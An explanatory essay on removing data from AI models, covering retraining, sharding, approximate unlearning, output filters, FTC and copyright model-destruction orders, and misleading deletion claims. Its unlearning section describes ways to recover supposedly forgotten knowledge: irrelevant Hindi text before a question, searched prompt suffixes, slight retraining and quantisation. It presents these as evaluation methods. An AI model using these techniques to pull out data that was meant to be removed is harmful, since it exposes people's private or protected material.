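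### Retraining from scratch or in shards

The surest way to remove a text from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch. The new weights cannot contain anything learned from that text. They may still contain the same facts if another source reported them, so to remove those too, the developer has to find every copy and retelling.

The CNIL lets developers collect requests and handle them together when they periodically retrain a model. A provider normally has one month to answer a request and can take two more in complex cases. If the next retraining falls after that deadline, the provider can use filters in the meantime. After retraining, it should supply the new version to its customers and, where necessary, require them by contract to stop using the old one.

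Sharded training reduces the retraining needed to remove a text from a model. *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method called SISA, in which a developer divides the training data into shards and trains a sub-model on each. The system combines the sub-models' answers. To remove a text, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard contained it.

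Suppose that training on all the data costs $10 million. With 20 equal shards, each sub-model costs about $500,000, so removing the essay costs $500,000. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If n requests fall randomly among S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^n)

With 20 requests and 20 shards, the developer would have to retrain about 12.8 shards on average, at a cost of $6.4 million. With 100 requests the average rises to 19.9 shards, which is almost the same as retraining the whole model. The developer can reduce the retraining by putting the texts most likely to attract requests into the same few shards, and by saving checkpoints during training so that it can restart from just before the essay was added.

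Sharding suits a system that sorts pictures into categories, because 20 sub-models can vote on the category. It is a poor fit for a large language model, because each sub-model would learn from only a twentieth of the text and the provider would have to run all 20 for every word of a reply.

### Approximate unlearning

Most research on language models therefore tries to change the existing weights. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) defines the aim formally. Let θ be the weights that a training procedure A produces from a dataset D, and let F be the part of D that the model should forget. Unlearning should give:

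Unlearn(θ, F) ≈ A(D without F)

In other words, the result should be practically indistinguishable from a model trained without F. Because developers want to avoid that training run, they usually look for weights that minimise a combined score:

forget loss on F + λ × retain loss on the rest of D

The forget loss is high while the model still predicts the essay well, and the retain loss is high if the model performs badly on everything else. The number λ sets how much the retain loss counts. If λ is too low, unlearning removes Pryce's essay but also much of the model's ability in English, and if it is too high, the model keeps its abilities but may also retain the essay.

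The method needs F, so a developer that deletes the essay from its files first may no longer have the text it needs to remove the essay from the model. The CNIL does not require developers to keep training data just to handle such requests. It suggests that the person making the request, here Pryce, could supply the information herself, such as the prompts that make the model reveal the essay.

A common unlearning technique reverses the training step, making "Pryce" less likely after "my friend Hannah". The model may then avoid the name after those words but still associate Pryce with a stroke, and a differently worded question could reveal that association. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, treats distinguishing deleted knowledge from suppressed knowledge as a central difficulty in checking whether unlearning has worked.

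Researchers test for suppression by trying to recover the knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) compared eight methods on three families of models. Two of the methods, RMU and TAR, held up well. When a model had been treated with another method, ELM, putting irrelevant Hindi text before the question restored its accuracy to 57.3%. The model evidently still contained much of the knowledge but had been trained not to output it in response to ordinary questions.

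*SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which attackers without access to the model's weights recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. They used software to search for strings of characters that drew out the answer when added to a prompt. The figure may be too high because, according to the review, this kind of search can make a model produce things it never learned. A fair test would run the same attack on a model trained without the data.

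Experiments that retrain the model slightly are more convincing. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from those. If unlearning had erased everything, relearning one person's birthday should not have revealed another's. Instead, the models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. A person who downloads published weights can do the same.

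Forgotten material can also return by accident when developers *quantise* a model, a common step that rounds its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantisation and 83% after quantisation to four bits per weight. This is probably because these methods change the weights so little that rounding cancels the change.

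RMU and TAR did better than the other methods in the prompt tests, so these results don't rule out every method. But resistance to prompts is weaker evidence of unlearning than resistance to retraining. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats rapid recovery after a little retraining as a sign of shallow suppression.

The difference matters legally because the EDPB's test for anonymity considers people with direct access to the weights. A developer that keeps its weights private could use unlearning to lower the risk from queries, and might persuade an authority that this is a proportionate answer to Pryce's request. It should not tell her that it has erased her data from the model unless it has tested for more than whether the model refuses to answer.

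### Filtering the output

The CNIL accepts output filters where retraining would be disproportionate, as long as the provider shows that users cannot get around them. It prefers filters that use general rules to detect and replace personal data in any answer, rather than filters that rely on a list of people who have complained.

One drawback of a list is that the provider must keep Pryce's name in order to suppress it. Another is that users can guess she objected if the chatbot answers questions about everyone else in her village. The CNIL therefore wants providers to keep such lists secure and to check whether the filter makes it easier to work out who was in the training data.

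Filters work far better on systems that retrieve documents. If the chatbot can answer questions about Pryce only because the essay is in its search index, the provider can remove the source by deleting the index entry, without changing the model. The CNIL warns that people may confuse retrieved answers with those that come from the model itself, so the provider should find out where an answer came from before deciding how to respond.

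### Everalbum and the deletion of models

US regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models without asking whether the weights contain anyone's data. The leading case concerns Everalbum, a California company whose Ever app stored people's photos and videos. According to the FTC, in February 2017 the company added a Friends feature that grouped photos by the faces in them, and it turned on face recognition by default for all users.

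From May 2018, Everalbum let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union choose whether to have face recognition. For everyone else, it stayed on and could not be turned off until April 2019, although the company had been saying since July 2018 that it would apply face recognition only if users activated it. Everalbum also took millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets. It used the resulting technology in its Friends feature and in face recognition services that it sold to businesses, though it did not give those businesses the photos.

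The company had also promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that the company had deleted none of them until at least October 2019.

The settlement, announced in January 2021 and made final that May, required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to them, and its models. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* quotes the wording, which covers models developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum therefore had to delete even a model trained mostly on public pictures if Ever photos had contributed to it.

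Everalbum had to give up its models, though nobody had to show that they had memorised a face. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes a statement by Commissioner Rohit Chopra that the order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In the statement, he also complained that the FTC had let earlier offenders keep such technology. On this reasoning, the company loses the models because of how it obtained the data, even if they retain none of it.

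The FTC applied the remedy to children's data in 2022. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app called Kurbo for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that it had collected their personal information without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data it had collected illegally from children under 13 and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

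The FTC's main complaint against Rite Aid in December 2023 was that the pharmacy chain's use of face recognition harmed customers. Rite Aid had used it to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that false matches led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent people. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

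The FTC now seems less willing to go this far. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March that deleting data and algorithms is among "the more extreme measures", according to Hughes and Whitford's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026). The agency has also set aside a 2024 order against the AI writing company Rytr, which Hogan Lovells interprets as a change of approach to AI enforcement in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026 it required an education technology company to delete data it did not need after a breach affecting more than 10.1 million students, according to *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026). The reported terms cover stored data and security, not models.

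### Destruction under US copyright law

Copyright law has allowed courts to order destruction for much longer. Under section 503 of the US statute, a court may impound allegedly infringing copies during a case and, in its final judgment, order their "destruction or other reasonable disposition". The section also covers plates, moulds, tapes and other articles used to reproduce such copies.

A model could fall under either part of section 503. If its weights contain an infringing copy of a novel, a court could order the weights destroyed as a copy. If the court found that the weights were not a copy, the rightholder could still argue that they resemble a printing plate because people use them to produce copies, but would need evidence that the model reproduces the work. A model that learned from a novel but cannot reproduce it is neither a copy nor a plate, so section 503 is narrower than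 the Everalbum order. If the training and any memorisation were fair use, there is no infringement to remedy.

In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, The New York Times asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its works. Under Section 503, a court "may" order destruction, so the Times could win on every claim and still not get it. A judge could instead, for example, set a deadline for replacing the model.

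### What the Bartz settlement destroyed

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the case about pirated books, required Anthropic to destroy files but not models. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic pays at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It must also destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and "any copies that originate from the torrented copies". It may keep its scans of print books, since Judge Alsup had found that scanning them was fair use.

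The clause might cover a model trained on the pirated files if the model's weights count as a copy that originates from them. The agreement does not mention this possibility, and the clause's heading, "Dataset Destruction Obligations", refers only to datasets. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of the two libraries was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially, so a dispute over the wording could concern only models it had not released commercially.

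One class member asked for the deletion of Anthropic's models anyway. In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the request as beyond the scope of the settlement. Class members gave up only claims about past copying. They can still sue over anything Anthropic's models output, such as a chapter of an author's novel reproduced by Claude.

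Anthropic had 30 days from the final judgment to destroy the files and certify their destruction. The deadline does not apply to files it has a legal duty to preserve as evidence. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have brought their own lawsuits, and they may need the files to prove what Anthropic copied.

### How a developer could obey the Munich order

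If the first Munich judgment survives the appeal, OpenAI will have to deal with the nine song lyrics inside its models, which it cannot simply delete from the weights. In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń (2025) considers selective removal technically impossible and concludes that courts will struggle to apply the usual remedies to models.

OpenAI would still have options. It could retrain without the lyrics, but it would first have to find every web page that quotes them. It could stop storing and offering the affected models in Germany. It could use approximate unlearning, but GEMA would presumably test the result with new prompts, and if a lyric reappeared after some Hindi filler text, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had been deleted. Buying a licence from GEMA would probably be cheapest.

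German law has a separate claim for the destruction of unlawful copies, but a court must refuse it if destruction would be disproportionate. Judges could use that limit to avoid ordering the destruction of a general-purpose model over a few songs.

Okoń would prefer to limit liability at an earlier stage. He suggests either that memorisation should not count as reproduction, or that developers should be liable only if they reproduce works intentionally or fail to take reasonable precautions. He also worries that the present approach favours companies that keep their weights private, because a developer that has published its weights can never fully obey an order to remove a song.

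### When is destroying a model proportionate?

The case against destroying a model is clearest when only one work is at issue. If retraining costs $10 million, an author whose book would bring $3,000 under the *Bartz* settlement could threaten the developer with a loss more than 3,000 times as large. The developer would pay far more than the book was worth to avoid that loss. Destruction would also take the model away from people who use it for unrelated work.

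A rule that companies may always keep what they derive from data, on the other hand, would weaken deletion orders, because a developer may no longer need the data by the time a regulator acts. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that an algorithm's functions come from the information it learned from. If Everalbum had only had to delete photos, it could have kept and gone on selling the face recognition technology it had built with them. Other companies would have learned that they could profit by training on data first and dealing with objections afterwards.

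A large payment can remove this incentive without destroying anything, as the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* probably does for pirated books. The FTC was less able to seek money from Everalbum, whose settlement included no fine. In April 2021, the month before that settlement became final, the US Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that one of the agency's main powers did not allow it to recover money for consumers. Where a regulator cannot take a company's profit, ordering it to delete the model may be the only sanction that matters to the company.

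Everalbum's models were also good candidates for destruction because they had one purpose, the company had misled the people whose faces it used, and it could build new models from photos it had permission to use. The case for destruction is much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot that learned from one stray essay, as in Pryce's case. Its provider could reasonably use a filter now and leave the essay out of the next training run. Models whose usefulness comes largely from unlawful data, such as a medical chatbot trained on stolen hospital letters, are harder cases. Damages would not stop the chatbot from revealing a patient's diagnosis, so there is a strong argument for deleting it even if retraining is expensive.

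### What "we do not store your content" can mean

Companies often describe all this to users in one sentence. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions, even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. EU consumer law similarly prohibits statements that deceive the average consumer, even if they are factually correct. Whether "we do not store your content" is honest therefore depends on how an ordinary user would understand it, not on copyright or privacy definitions.

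Most users would probably take the statement to mean that nobody can get the essay from the company after the chatbot has replied. The statement is fair if the text and the values in working memory disappear within moments. It is misleading if a safety log keeps the essay for 30 days, even if the company regards logs as separate from storage. It is also misleading if a "memory" records Pryce's stroke in the chatbot's own words, since users who want to keep a friend's illness private don't want it recorded in any wording.

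A technically minded company is most likely to mislead users about deletion when it keeps embeddings. A service that deletes an essay but keeps an embedding of every sentence might sincerely say that it stores only numbers, but this gives users a false sense of safety. The claim is easier to defend if the service keeps one embedding for the whole essay, but "we delete your text and keep a numerical index of it" would be more accurate. The Everalbum order already forbids the company to misrepresent how it keeps or deletes personal information, "including face embeddings".

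"We do not train on your content" is a clearer promise about model weights than "our model does not store your content". A company can check whether it put an essay in a training set, but it can rarely prove that a model trained on that essay retained nothing from it.

Regulators have shown interest in such statements. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that AI companies "not infrequently" made "wildly inaccurate" representations, according to DLA Piper (2025). A business contract can define "zero data retention" and list the exceptions, but a consumer who sees only the slogan will not know that there are exceptions. A detailed privacy policy does not necessarily correct a misleading headline.

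A more reliable statement specifies what the company keeps and for how long: "We delete your files and their search index within 30 days of your request, unless the law requires us to keep them. We do not use them to train models." Without the exception for legal duties, a company that promised in good faith to delete every chat would break its promise if a court ordered it to preserve them.
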